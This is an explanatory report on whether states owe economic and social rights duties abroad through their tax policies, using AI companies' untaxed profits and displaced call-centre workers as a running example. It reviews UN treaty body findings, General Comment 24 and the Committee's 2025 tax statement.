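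But the gap returns every year, so after ten years of borrowing the state would owe an extra 29 per cent of a year's value added, before interest and assuming no further growth. Eventually it might have to make larger cuts than the ones it had avoided. The Committee requires social security schemes to be sustainable for future generations and lists a failure to keep state pensions financially sustainable among possible violations. Borrowing is therefore easiest to defend for a limited time, for example while the government negotiates a treaty or sets up a new tax, and it is the only option that the letter's word "temporary" fits well.

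Taxing AI income at source does best under the tests. It doesn't directly reduce anyone's existing rights, and it is one of the tax measures that states should consider under the letter. It would raise about €3, including the consumption tax on what the state or its residents then spend. Its weakness is that AI suppliers may add the tax to their prices, as Anthropic's terms allow, which would leave hospitals and schools that buy AI services with less money for everything else. A government could refund the tax to them or exempt their purchases.

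The Committee could not simply order the state to adopt the tax at source, because states have discretion over their policies. A state that closed the gap with a consumption tax and protected poor households would not have taken an unjustified backward step. The tax at source matters most when a government cuts health care instead of adopting it. The government would then have to show that a treaty ruled the tax out, that it had asked for better terms, or that retaliation would have cost more than the tax raised.

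Even if the state could show all of this and held growth in the rest of its budget to the growth of wages, it would still be about €0.20 short. It could cover that by cutting public services by 1 per cent or by raising the consumption tax by a quarter of a percentage point, so even this small cut would need a reason beyond the loss of AI income.

The result would be different in a country where automation reduced revenue, or where many displaced workers stayed unemployed and claimed benefits. The Philippines could lose the taxes on its agents' wages without gaining any AI profit to tax. If it had raised what revenue it reasonably could, sought help from abroad and protected essential services, it could make a serious case for cutting other services. It would still have to consult the people affected and restore the services when it could afford to.

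## Does economic and social rights law bind a state toward people in other countries?

A state that controls foreign territory, for example as an occupying power, owes economic and social rights to the people there. Governments and UN experts disagree about whether the law also binds a state whose tax rules or companies merely affect people abroad. The Committee says the Covenant binds such a state, and it applied this view to tax in 2017, but some industrialised countries have accepted only a moral duty. The dispute matters most to the agents in Manila, because their own government has no AI profit to tax and would have to look abroad for help.

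### What the text leaves open

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, also adopted in 1966, makes each state responsible for people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The Covenant on economic and social rights has no such clause, and its Article 2(1) requires states to act "individually and through international assistance and co-operation".

The Committee thinks the omission is significant because article 14, on free primary education, does refer to a state's own territories. If the drafters limited that article, they presumably left the others unlimited. A sceptical government can reply that treaties normally apply at home, so nobody needed to say so. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds each party "in respect of its entire territory" unless the parties intended something else. But that rule mainly stops a state from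 excluding one of its provinces, and it does not limit the state's duties to its own territory.

The drafting history does not settle the matter either. In 1951 the French jurist René Cassin said that the reference to cooperation filled the gap between what states could do and what the treaty would require of them. Coomans (2011), in *The Extraterritorial Scope of the International Covenant*, cites this remark to support the view that the drafters intended the treaty to have some international reach. The remark fits a narrower view just as well, since Cassin was describing how a poor state might meet its obligations to its own people.

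According to De Schutter, Eide and colleagues (2012), in *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on Extraterritorial Obligations of States*, the drafters agreed that poor states would need help but not on whether they could claim it as a right, and they never voted on the question. They did accept a Syrian amendment to article 11, on the standard of living, which bases cooperation on "free consent" and was meant to make clear that assistance was voluntary. The Congo's delegate pointed out in 1962 that consent also matters to the recipient, which should not have to accept aid from a donor seeking its own profit. The amendment is evidence against a right to demand aid, but it has little bearing on whether a state may damage people's rights abroad.

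### Two readings of "co-operation"

Donald (2019), in *Revenue Mobilization Accountability*, distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. It could require states to work together so that each can secure the rights of its own people, or to secure everyone's rights together. Donald prefers the first, narrower meaning. On that reading, the Philippines must seek help for its dismissed agents, but no other state has to provide it.

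Some industrialised countries took a similar position when states were negotiating the Covenant's complaints procedure. They accepted a moral responsibility to cooperate but denied that the Covenant created a legal one. Israel has gone further and told the Committee that the Covenant is territorially bound and does not apply in the West Bank and Gaza. The Committee rejected this and said the Covenant covers all territory and people under a state's effective control.

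Other governments read the treaty more broadly, and De Schutter and colleagues see wide agreement that it creates at least some duties abroad. They cite UN General Assembly resolutions on the right to food, which say states "should make all efforts" to keep their trade agreements and other international policies from harming that right in other countries. But a government can vote for such a resolution without accepting that it has a legal duty.

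### The Maastricht Principles

In September 2011 a group of legal experts met in Maastricht and adopted the fullest statement of the case for extraterritorial obligations, the International Commission of Jurists' *Maastricht Principles on Extraterritorial Obligations of States* (2012). They concluded that a state has obligations in any situation where:

- it exercises authority or effective control, whether lawfully or not
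- its acts or omissions have foreseeable effects on economic and social rights, at home or abroad
- it can exercise decisive influence, or take measures to realise the rights abroad, without breaking international law

Courts and treaty bodies have widely accepted control as a ground for human rights obligations abroad, but it is of little use in a tax case because the home state of an AI company does not control Manila or London. Coomans finds it hard to think of any situation except occupation in which a state has effective control over economic and social rights abroad.

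A claim about tax would therefore have to rely on foreseeable effects or on influence. To support the use of foreseeable effects, De Schutter and colleagues cite decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the civil and political covenant. These decisions concerned matters such as detention and military action, where a state's agents had direct contact with the victim or the people holding the victim. In one, a complaint against Romania by a man detained in Iraq, the Committee said that the risk of a violation abroad had to be a "necessary and foreseeable consequence" of what the state did. Very few effects of a tax law are necessary in that sense.

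The Maastricht experts accept that no state has to secure the rights of everyone in the world, and that a state is not necessarily liable where the link between its conduct and the harm is remote. They also say that another state's misconduct does not excuse the host state, which must still do everything it can for its own people.

Governments have not adopted the Principles. The Committee describes them as a restatement of existing law that also contributes to the law's "progressive development". Where they go beyond existing law, they are evidence of what experts want states to accept. Donald notes that the International Bar Association relied on them in 2013 to argue that states must change tax laws that damage rights abroad, while admitting that neither governments nor the UN had endorsed them.

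### The duty not to harm

In *General comment No. 24 (2017) on State obligations*, which deals with business activities, the Committee adopted much of the same approach. It said that states must not interfere "directly or indirectly" with the rights of people in other countries, and must not obstruct another state from meeting its obligations under the Covenant. It called the duty not to obstruct particularly relevant to tax treaties.

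Part of the legal basis is the rule that a state may not let its territory be used to damage another state. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in the United States. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mine explosions that struck British warships in Albanian waters. The rule is part of customary law, so it binds states that have never joined the Covenant. But both cases concerned physical damage, and the duty was owed to another state, not to individuals.

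The Committee connects this rule with human rights by relying on a 2012 resolution of the Human Rights Council, which endorsed guidelines on extreme poverty under which states should avoid creating a foreseeable risk to the rights of poor people abroad. This is weak support for a legal duty, because the Council cannot make binding law for states.

Economic sanctions provide a better precedent. The Committee said in 1997 that anyone who takes even partial responsibility for the situation in a country must do everything within their power to protect the population's economic and social rights. Donald accepts that a state imposing sanctions must make sure they do not deprive people of food, although she would limit the duty to the effects of the sanctions. Even this limited duty would mean that effective control is not the only basis for duties abroad, because a state can block another country's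 imports without controlling any of its territory.

The duty not to harm is therefore the most secure of the three duties that the Committee applies beyond occupied territory. It would cover a rich state that threatened to cut off a poor country's medicine unless that country gave up a tax that paid for its clinics. It is much harder to apply to a rich state that declines to improve a tax treaty, because the refusal leaves the poor country no worse off than before.

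### The duty to regulate companies

General Comment 24 also requires states to prevent and redress abuses that their companies commit abroad. A state may regulate companies that are incorporated under its laws or have their headquarters or main place of business on its territory. According to the Committee, a state breaches the Covenant if it fails to take reasonable measures that could have prevented a foreseeable abuse, even if the abuse also had other causes. The state should require parent companies to check their subsidiaries and suppliers for such abuses. The Committee does not regard this as legislating for another country, since the rule applies to the parent company at home.

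The commentary to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, says that human rights law generally allows states to regulate what their companies do abroad but does not generally require them to. The Committee cites the Guiding Principles several times but goes further on this point. Some governments have since passed laws requiring companies to examine their foreign suppliers. These laws are weak evidence of an international duty, since a government may pass one for policy reasons alone.

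Even on the Committee's view, the duty applies only when there is an abuse to prevent. An AI company that sells subscriptions from California and pays all the tax it owes has not violated anyone's rights merely because a British firm dismisses its staff. The duty would be more relevant if the company hid income that the host state was entitled to tax.

### What paragraph 37 adds on tax

Paragraph 37 of the general comment asks states to encourage businesses not to undermine the countries where they operate, for instance through tax evasion or avoidance. It also says that states should:

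- combat transfer pricing practices (presumably abusive ones)
- deepen international tax cooperation
- explore taxing a multinational group as a single firm, with developed countries imposing a minimum corporate tax rate in the meantime

These recommendations use the word "should", but the Committee is firmer in another passage, where it says that cutting corporate tax rates "solely with a view to attracting investors" is inconsistent with states' duties because it starts a race to the bottom that makes it harder for all countries to raise revenue. The Center for Economic and Social Rights, which campaigns on these issues, called the document the Committee's "most definitive statement yet" that tax dodging and the policies behind it conflict with governments' duties (CESR 2017). The word "solely" makes a breach difficult to prove, since a government can nearly always give another reason for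 cutting a tax, such as simplifying the system or helping small firms.

The passage on low rates also does little to help a state that has lost AI income. If the home state raised its corporate tax from 21 to 30 per cent, it would collect £300,000 instead of £210,000 on the £1 million of profit from the call-centre subscription. Britain would still collect nothing, because the treaty bars it from taxing that profit.

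Taxing the group as a single firm could help more. If the AI company made 5 per cent of its sales in Britain, and states divided its worldwide profit according to sales alone, Britain could tax 5 per cent of that profit. But in paragraph 37 the Committee only asks states to explore the idea and does not say how to divide the profit. It returned to these questions in its 2025 tax statement.

### The duty to help

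The duty to assist has the clearest basis in the treaty's wording, but it is the one governments resist most. In 1990 the Committee called international cooperation for development "an obligation of all States", especially those able to help others. It has since urged rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their gross national product in aid. The Maastricht experts add that a state able to help must consider a request for assistance in good faith.

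Donald argues that aid is voluntary because the Committee usually writes that states "should" provide it. The 1990 wording is stronger, but the Committee has never said how much one state owes another. The Philippines could ask the United States, Britain or Japan to help retrain its call-centre agents, and each could reply that it already gives aid elsewhere. On the Committee's reading, refusing this request would probably not put a state in breach, though refusing all cooperation would.

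### The case against duties abroad

Both sides cite the International Court of Justice's 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. The Covenant has no clause on its scope, and the Court suggested that this might be because the rights it guarantees are "essentially territorial". This is the best judicial support for the narrow reading. But the Court immediately added that the Covenant could also apply to territory where a state has jurisdiction but not sovereignty, and it found that Israel was bound in the occupied territory. It also said that Israel must not obstruct these rights in areas of government it had handed over to the Palestinian authorities.

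That last point resembles the Committee's rule against obstructing another state. But it arose under occupation, and the Court did not suggest that a state owes the same duty to people in a country it does not occupy. The opinion therefore shows that the Covenant can apply abroad, but it gives little support for a duty concerning tax.

Donald mainly disputes the argument that states violate human rights when they help companies avoid tax elsewhere. Her leading example is Luxembourg, where leaked documents revealed at least 548 secret rulings that reduced multinational companies' tax bills. She accepts that such practices cause severe harm but denies that the Covenant prohibits them.

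One of her arguments rests on article 23, which lists forms of international action such as concluding treaties, giving technical assistance and holding meetings. She finds nothing in the list that would require a state to change its domestic law to benefit foreigners. But the list is open-ended and begins with concluding treaties, so it does not exclude a duty concerning tax treaties. Donald replies that a state negotiating a treaty needs to seek good terms only for its own residents, but that follows only if the narrow reading is correct.

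She also points to the 2008 complaints procedure, which is open only to people "under the jurisdiction" of the state they accuse. She argues that if states had duties to people elsewhere, those people would have no remedy. Coomans offers the simpler explanation that without this clause, anyone in the world could have complained about any participating state, which governments would never have accepted. The clause can therefore limit who may complain without limiting states' duties.

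Her practical objection is stronger. Almost every law has some effect abroad, and she thinks it would be absurd to make states consider every such effect. Suppose Paraguay taxes a foreign investor's profit at 10 per cent, and the investor's home state taxes the same profit at 21 per cent but gives credit for tax already paid. The home state collects the remaining 11 per cent. The investor gains nothing from Paraguay's low rate, so Paraguay has given up revenue without becoming more attractive. A rule against every measure that costs another country revenue would prohibit this credit, which is an ordinary method of preventing double taxation.

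This objection does not settle the question of Luxembourg's rulings, because a secret ruling can keep another tax office from finding out about income it has a right to tax. That effect is much more direct than making a low rate less attractive. Donald also writes that nobody has applied the Covenant to harmful international tax practices, but the Committee had done so two years earlier in General Comment 24.

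She could answer that the Committee is not a party to the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice helps determine what a treaty means if it shows that the parties themselves agree on the interpretation. The objections of industrialised countries make it hard to claim such agreement on tax.

### How courts have treated pollution across borders

Since 2017, international courts and treaty bodies have considered what a state owes to people abroad who are harmed by pollution. Their reasoning is the most promising model for tax cases because, as in tax cases, the victims live outside the state's territory and have no contact with its officials.

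| Decision | Did it accept a human rights duty to people abroad? | Legal force and result |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2017 | Yes, if the state controls the activity that causes the harm | Advisory opinion |
| UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, *Sacchi*, 2021 | Yes, on similar reasoning | Not binding; the complaints failed on procedure |
| European Court of Human Rights, *Duarte Agostinho*, 2024 | No | Binding decision; the complaints failed |
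| International Court of Justice, climate opinion, 2025 | Left largely open; the Court relied mainly on duties between states | Advisory opinion |

The Inter-American Court was answering a request from Colombia, which was concerned about damage from large construction projects in the Caribbean. In earlier cases, courts had mostly asked whether a state controlled the victim or the place where the victim was. The Inter-American Court asked instead whether the state controlled the activity that caused the damage. If it did, and the activity caused a violation of rights in another country, the victims there came within that state's jurisdiction.

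In *Sacchi*, sixteen children complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted the Inter-American test. It reasoned that each state could regulate the sources of emissions on its territory and could reasonably foresee the harm to children elsewhere. Each state remained responsible even though many countries had contributed. But the Committee rejected the complaints because the children had not tried the national courts first.

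Six young people in Portugal brought a similar case against their own country and 32 others. The European Court accepted that states have ultimate control over emissions from their territory, but ruled that this control did not bring people in other countries within their jurisdiction. Otherwise, it said, a state could owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world. The court therefore rejected the claims against the 32 other states. It also rejected the claim against Portugal, because the applicants had not used the Portuguese courts.

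In July 2025, the International Court of Justice advised that customary law requires every state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. It recognised that climate damage is harder to trace to one state than local pollution is, but said that a causal link is not impossible to prove. The Court also discussed human rights, but did not settle how far each treaty applies beyond a state's borders.

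The European decision does not directly limit the Covenant, because the European Convention covers only people within a state's jurisdiction, a restriction the Covenant lacks. But the conventions behind the two favourable decisions also mention jurisdiction, so the wording alone does not explain the different results. The European judges were concerned about duties without limit, and that concern is even stronger for a treaty whose text sets no limit, so anyone who wants to extend the Covenant abroad needs to explain where the duties stop.

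### Can a tax rule be like smoke?

A home state's parliament can change its tax rules directly, but it can reduce emissions only by influencing what thousands of companies and households do. If control over the source of harm were enough to bind a state toward people in other countries, tax would be an easier case than climate change.

The damage caused by the tax rule is harder to identify than a smelter's. A farmer next to a smelter has a recognised right not to have crops ruined by fumes. But no general rule of international law determines whether Britain or the United States may tax the £1 million of profit in the AI subscription, and their treaty gives that right to the United States. American taxation harms Britain only if Britain had the better claim to the money, which is the point the two countries would be disputing.

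Britain also agreed to that treaty, unlike the farmers, who never agreed to the fumes. Consent would be less convincing if a much weaker country had signed under pressure or without the staff to work out the treaty's cost.

There are also more steps between the tax rule and the harm to a person's rights. Suppose a treaty prevents a host state from taxing AI profits, and a patient there later goes without an operation. The host government could have paid for the operation by raising another tax, borrowing or cutting something else, but chose not to. In the EU model it would usually have had that choice, since revenue still rose slightly. General Comment 24 allows for a harm to have several causes, so the host government's choices do not automatically relieve the home state of responsibility. But they make it hard to call the missed operation a necessary, or even foreseeable, consequence of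 the treaty.

Secret tax rulings and bank secrecy are closer to pollution. The state that provides them controls the source of the harm, can foresee the loss and may keep the other state from discovering it. The other state also had an existing right to tax the income, so there is no need to decide who should have had that right. A home state that openly taxes its own AI company under an ordinary treaty is doing something quite different, even if the host state loses just as much money.

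The argument against threats does not need the pollution analogy, because a home state that threatens heavy tariffs to stop another country from taxing AI sales is acting directly on that country's government, as it would with sanctions. The International Commission of Jurists' text forbids conduct that "impairs the ability of another State" to meet its obligations. Whether a threat does so depends on how much the other country relies on the tax. Britain could replace £80,000 in digital services tax from one subscription without closing a school, but a poor country that depended on such a tax to pay its teachers might have to close some. The home state would struggle to claim that it had not foreseen this.

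Even this argument is of little use to the agents in Manila, who lost their jobs because a British firm bought a lawful product that did the work more cheaply. If this made the AI company's home state responsible, a state could violate human rights through almost any export that displaced foreign workers. Unless a home state has done something more, such as threatening the Philippines or helping a company hide income there, the agents' government has to rely on the duty to help, under which it can ask for assistance but cannot name an amount that any particular state must pay.

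## What have UN treaty bodies told states about tax and its effects abroad?

UN treaty bodies have told several rich countries and tax havens to ensure that their tax rules do not drain revenue from other countries, or at least to study whether they do. In February 2025 the Committee made this a general duty in a statement on tax. Most of the advice concerns evasion, avoidance and secrecy, but an AI company selling from abroad under an ordinary tax treaty can owe the host state nothing without using any of them. The findings are also not binding. In 2016 one committee asked Switzerland for a study of its tax rules, and it had to ask again in 2022.

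### 184 findings, mostly about tax at home

Human Rights Watch searched a UN database of human rights recommendations for words containing "tax". Its first search returned 259 entries, and it kept 168 after removing irrelevant ones, such as references to taxis. Later searches brought the total to 184 concluding observations, dating from June 2007 to May 2025.

| Treaty body | Concluding observations on tax |
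|---|---|
| Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | 85 |
| Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women | 40 |
| Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | 24 |
| Committee on the Rights of the Child | 21 |
| Human Rights Committee | 6 |
| Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination | 4 |
| Committee on Migrant Workers | 4 |

The country list in Human Rights Watch's *Database of UN Human Rights Treaty Bodies' Statements on Taxation* has 103 names, although the organization gives the number of countries as 98. Guatemala has the most entries, with six. Switzerland, Ireland and the United Kingdom have four each.

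The researchers also sorted the entries by theme, using their own judgment and allowing an entry to count under several themes. The largest theme, with 76 entries, is discrimination and the effect of taxes on particular groups. Only 34 entries, fewer than one in five, deal with effects abroad or international cooperation, and some of those are general calls to fight tax evasion.

The total counts all the committees' mentions of tax, including those that don't criticise it. In one entry, for example, a committee asks Angola to waive taxes and customs duties on mobility aids for people with disabilities. The search would also have missed any finding that referred to "public revenue" without using the word "tax".

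The United States does not appear in the list. The 34 entries on effects abroad come from the committees that monitor the Covenant and the conventions on women's and children's rights. The United States has ratified none of these three treaties, so the committees do not review its compliance with them.

A country that loses AI income is more likely to be told to collect more tax itself. In 2024 the Committee told Malawi to expand its tax base, increase its corporate income tax and review its tax breaks for companies. It also suggested seeking help from Tax Inspectors Without Borders, a programme that lends experienced auditors to developing countries. These auditors could check what a local subsidiary pays its foreign parent for an AI model, but they could do little about an AI company with no subsidiary in Malawi.

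### Switzerland's missing assessment

In 2016, the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW Committee) reviewed Switzerland. This was the first treaty body review to deal expressly with cross-border tax abuse, according to an account on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre website. Five organisations, including the Tax Justice Network and a human rights clinic at New York University, had pressed the committee to address the issue. They argued that women suffer most when a government loses revenue, because women often take over the care that public services no longer provide.

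Switzerland accepted at the hearing that tax abuse can harm development and gender equality. It did not commit to assessing its own policies, according to Fowler's article for the Tax Justice Network, *Switzerland in the UN hot seat over impact of its tax policies*.

The committee then expressed concern that Swiss financial secrecy and corporate tax rules had a "potentially negative impact" on other states' ability to pay for women's rights. It asked for regular, independent assessments of these effects, with public methods and findings, but did not find that Switzerland had harmed anyone. The tax recommendation was not among the four on which Switzerland had to report back within two years.

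In its next report, Switzerland (2022) answered a question about its extraterritorial obligations by describing its policy on business and human rights, including about 30 training sessions it had organised for companies. Tax Justice Network (2022) criticised the answer for not mentioning tax. The network's own accounts of the independent assessment are hard to reconcile. It reported in an earlier article that the government had refused one, but in 2022 it wrote that a national action plan included the intention to carry one out, and it asked for the results.

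At the next hearing, in October 2022, a committee member asked whether Switzerland had tried to assess how its tax and secrecy policies affected women's rights. The delegation replied that financial secrecy was "no longer a reality" because Switzerland had removed bank secrecy over the past decade, according to UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women Congratulate* (2022). The UN's summary does not include an answer about the assessment.

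The reply had some substance, since Switzerland began automatically sending bank account information to foreign tax offices in 2018, which helps other countries find money their residents have hidden. But this does not help them tax a company's profit if a treaty reserves that profit for Switzerland, so the reply answered only half of the question. The CEDAW Committee repeated its 2016 request almost word for word. In its follow-up report two years later, Switzerland (2024) addressed four other recommendations.

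When the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights reviewed Switzerland in 2019, it concentrated on enforcement. It asked for strict measures against tax evasion by companies and wealthy people, and for proper regulation of banks and other financial institutions. Switzerland could meet these requests without examining the effects of its lawful corporate tax rules.

### From the Bahamas to Ireland

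Other committees' requests to low-tax countries and financial centres followed. They range from studying a problem to preventing it.

| State | Committee and year | What the committee asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Bahamas | Women's rights, 2018 | Financial and tax policies that do not negatively affect women's rights |
| Mauritius | Women's rights, 2018 | Independent, regular and public assessments of how its financial and corporate tax policies affect women abroad |
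| Mauritius | Economic and social rights, 2019 | A new look at corporate income tax, and an active role in raising corporate taxation across the region |
| United Kingdom | Women's rights, 2019 | Public ownership registers in its territories, assessments of effects at home and abroad, and revised tax laws |
| Luxembourg | Economic and social rights, 2022 | Stronger measures against cross-border evasion and fraud, so that other countries can pay for the rights |
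| Netherlands | Child rights, 2022 | Independent assessments to ensure that its policies do not contribute to tax abuse by Dutch companies abroad |
| Ireland | Child rights, 2023 | Tax policies that do not contribute to abuse by Irish-registered companies operating abroad |

None of these recommendations mentions AI, automation or digital sales. The ones to the Bahamas and the United Kingdom and both to Mauritius could still matter for AI income because they cover lawful tax policies as well as abuse.

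In the Bahamas' review, experts asked how the country made sure that its tax laws did not stop other countries from raising money for programmes for women, according to UN Geneva (2018). The government replied that its international legal division monitored tax issues and money laundering and took part in information-exchange programmes (IWRAW Asia Pacific's *#CEDAW71*). Like the Swiss reply, this answer dealt with hidden money. But the Bahamas had no corporate income tax at the time, so a company could pay nothing on its profits there without hiding them.

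At the same session, the women's rights committee asked Mauritius how women benefited from a social projects fund, into which companies pay 2 per cent of their profit. A year later, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights praised the foundation behind such projects and accepted that Mauritius needed foreign investment. But it was concerned that the country's low corporate tax rate might leave too little money for public policies.

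The advice to Mauritius on regional tax rates is unusual because it concerns a tax rate that anyone can look up. If every country in a region raised its tax rate, companies would have less reason to move profits between them. That could help a state keep the tax on a local AI subsidiary, but it would not help the state tax a subscription bought directly from a company in California.

Britain is the host state in the call-centre example, but several of its overseas territories and Crown dependencies are tax havens. According to the Tax Justice Network, the women's rights committee asked Britain before its 2019 review hearing what it had done to assess the effects of its tax and secrecy rules, and named the Cayman Islands as an example.

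The CEDAW Committee welcomed a British law of May 2018 that requires the government to help the overseas territories set up public registers of who really owns their companies. That law was already in force when the committee asked for the registers, so later progress on them would be weak evidence that the review had an effect. The committee was blunter about tax than it had been with Switzerland, writing that the offshore regimes "continue to enable" multinational companies and wealthy people to avoid tax, at a significant cost in public revenue.

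The stated purpose of the recommendation to Luxembourg is to help other countries fund economic and social rights. But it covers only illicit flows, evasion and fraud, so Luxembourg could comply fully and still keep every rule that lets a company reduce its tax legally.

The Irish recommendation could similarly be difficult to apply to the Dublin companies through which some AI developers serve European customers. The child rights committee would need to show "tax abuse", which the recommendation does not define. If the margin that OpenAI's Irish subsidiary earns on its costs is a fair price for what it does, it is hard to say what Ireland should change.

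### What the Irish and Dutch governments had already studied

Years before the child rights committee raised the matter, Ireland and the Netherlands had both studied how their tax rules affected poorer countries. The Irish finance ministry commissioned a study from the IBFD, a tax research organisation in Amsterdam, and published it in 2015. The researchers concluded that the Irish tax system on its own was unlikely to cost developing countries much revenue, partly because those countries had little trade and investment with Ireland.

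The Dutch foreign ministry's evaluation department published a study of Dutch corporate tax policy and developing countries in 2013. That year the government also offered to add anti-abuse rules to its tax treaties with 23 developing countries. The Dutch case shows that a government can examine the effects of its tax policy abroad and act on them without waiting for a human rights committee. The study was about tax revenue, however, and not children's rights.

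A study that relied on investment figures, as the Irish one partly did, could miss income from AI subscriptions sold over the internet. To include it, researchers would have to start from sales in each country, estimate the profit on those sales, and compare the tax the country collects with what it could have collected under different rules.

The last step, from lost revenue to lost services, would be the least certain because researchers would need to guess how the government would have spent the money and whether it could have raised it another way. A range of estimates would reflect that uncertainty more honestly than a single figure, and might still be enough for a home state to judge whether the problem was worth its attention.

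### The Committee's 2025 statement on tax

In paragraph 10 of its statement of February 2025, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wrote that article 2(1) of the Covenant requires states to ensure that their tax policies "do not undermine the capacity of other countries" to raise revenue for Covenant rights. It therefore advised every party to the Covenant to commission an independent assessment of how its national and international tax policies affect other countries, especially developing ones, and to correct the policies if necessary. The UN women's rights committee had already asked Switzerland for such an assessment.

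The Committee used "require" for the duty itself and "should" for the assessment. On that wording, a state breaches the treaty if its tax policy undermines another country, but not merely by skipping the assessment, which the Committee only advised.

In its footnotes, the Committee supports its call for fair and effective taxes at home with 18 of its own country reviews. For the duty toward other countries, it cites only its own General Comment 24, and for the assessment, it cites the non-binding UN guidelines on extreme poverty. The duty toward other countries therefore rests on much less practice than the advice on domestic tax, although the Committee could also have cited its review of Luxembourg.

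It is harder to say what counts as undermining another country. The Committee's examples are low effective corporate tax rates, wasteful incentives, weak enforcement, tax havens and financial secrecy. They do not include an ordinary tax treaty that lets California's AI companies sell in Britain without paying British tax on their profits, but the Committee also wants states to assess their "international tax policies", which plainly include treaties. A home state following the advice would have to work out what its treaties cost its partners, even if it concluded that the terms were fair.

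In paragraph 11, the Committee says states should act against the misuse of transfer pricing and regulate shell companies that exist to shift profits. It also calls for a global minimum tax on large multinationals "across all jurisdictions where they operate". In January 2026, less than a year later, governments, many of them parties to the Covenant, exempted American corporate groups from part of the OECD's minimum tax. That decision goes against the Committee's advice and shows that the advice had little influence compared with American pressure.

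The same paragraph repeats General Comment 24's suggestion that states explore taxing a multinational as a single firm. It adds that states should divide the tax fairly among the countries where the firm carries out its activities. It does not specify whether selling counts as an activity or whether only staff, offices and data centres do.

The Committee addresses negotiations in paragraphs 14 and 15. In paragraph 14, it says that states have an obligation to strengthen cooperation on tax, and it encourages them to exchange more information and set up a public global register of who owns which assets. In paragraph 15, it asks states not to take decisions or cast votes that limit other states' ability to pay for human rights.

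This last request comes closest to the dispute over AI income, because it would apply to a home state that voted against letting customers' countries tax digital services. But the home state could answer that it needs the revenue for its own schools and hospitals. Every rule on who may tax a profit limits some country's revenue, and the Committee doesn't say how to weigh one country's need against another's. Its concern for developing countries suggests that the poorer country should come first, which would help the Philippines or Kenya much more than Britain.

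### Baker's objections

Baker, the barrister who doubts that joining the Covenant obliges a state to help negotiate a tax treaty, also objects to how the Committee wrote the statement. He says few people knew it was being drafted and, as far as he could find out, nobody on the UN's committee of tax experts did. He thinks the Committee lacks expertise in tax and therefore relies too much on campaign groups, whose influence he sees in its call for a public asset register and its support for taxing multinationals as single firms.

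CESR's *UN CESCR issues historic statement on tax and human rights* reports that the organisation and its partners had argued for such a statement for over a year. CESR's programme director addressed the Committee on 28 February 2025, and the statement came out shortly afterwards.

The speech can hardly have shaped the Committee's statement, which the Committee adopted the same day. GI-ESCR, CESR and Tax Justice Network's *Joint Statement* (2025) also linked tax with slavery, colonialism and reparations, none of which the Committee mentions. The Committee did support the UN tax convention and the assessment of effects abroad, as the campaigners wanted. Campaigners probably had more influence on whether the Committee spoke about tax, and on which topics it chose, than on its exact words.

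Baker's point about the tax experts is harder to answer, because the Committee itself says in its statement that tax policy should be transparent and open to participation. Consulting the UN's tax committee would have taken little effort and might have led to a better account of which reforms poor countries can carry out. Baker doubts, for instance, that current designs for a global minimum tax benefit developing countries.

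Baker complains that countries need different taxes. The Committee left room for this by introducing its list of domestic measures with the words "could consider" and asking for international rules that reflect countries' different needs and capacities. Baker's objection is stronger on VAT, because the Committee told states to avoid regressive taxes "such as value added tax" where these fall disproportionately on women with low incomes. Baker points out that a government can charge less VAT on food and fuel and more on luxuries.

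Baker expects the statement to go out of date quickly because it reflects the current interests of campaigners. The American exemption from the minimum tax supports him on that topic. But the duty not to undermine other countries' revenue and the request for assessments do not depend on any particular reform. A committee also needs less expertise to request a study than to tell a government which tax to adopt.

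Baker is closer to the Committee on the duty toward other countries than his criticism suggests. He writes that there is "much to be said" for reading article 2(1) as requiring states to consider how their tax policies affect other countries and what those countries' interests are, though he adds that not everyone agrees. A state could meet that duty by studying the harm and then deciding to accept it, whereas the Committee would require the state to correct it. Both the reading Baker discusses and the Committee's position require states to assess the effects of their tax policies abroad, which makes that requirement the easiest part of the statement to defend.

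### How much weight a court would give these findings

In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that it should give "great weight" to the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the treaty on civil and political rights, which the Committee monitors, though the Court did not have to follow that interpretation. Guinea had brought the case against the Democratic Republic of the Congo over the detention and expulsion of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman. The Court reasoned that the law should be clear and consistent, and that both individuals and states should know their rights and obligations.

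In 2021 the Court showed the limits of this approach. The United Arab Emirates had ordered Qataris to leave during a political dispute in 2017, and Qatar argued that this was discrimination based on "national origin" under the treaty against racial discrimination. The committee that monitors the treaty had concluded that the treaty could cover differences based on current nationality. The Court considered this view but rejected it, reading "national origin" as something a person has from birth, unlike nationality, which can change. Qatar's case therefore failed before the Court reached the merits.

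A court deciding a tax case would probably also start with the words of the Covenant. "International assistance and co-operation" is much vaguer than "national origin", so the text leaves more room for the Committee's reading, though it also leaves room for the narrower one that Donald prefers.

A document's weight in court also depends on what kind of document it is. In the Diallo case, the Court pointed to the Human Rights Committee's large body of decisions, particularly on individual complaints, where the committee hears both sides and gives its reasons. A recommendation on tax in a country review is often a single paragraph with no legal argument. General Comment 24 would therefore carry more weight than the 2025 statement, and the statement more than the advice to Ireland or Luxembourg. Baker suggests that the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights may have chosen the less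 formal kind of document in 2025 because it lacks tax expertise.

The women's rights committee worried that Switzerland might reduce the "maximum available resources" of other states, but that phrase comes from the Covenant, not the women's convention. The committee based its recommendation on its own earlier interpretation of states' general duties. The child rights committee has firmer support in its treaty, because the Convention on the Rights of the Child refers to both available resources and international cooperation.

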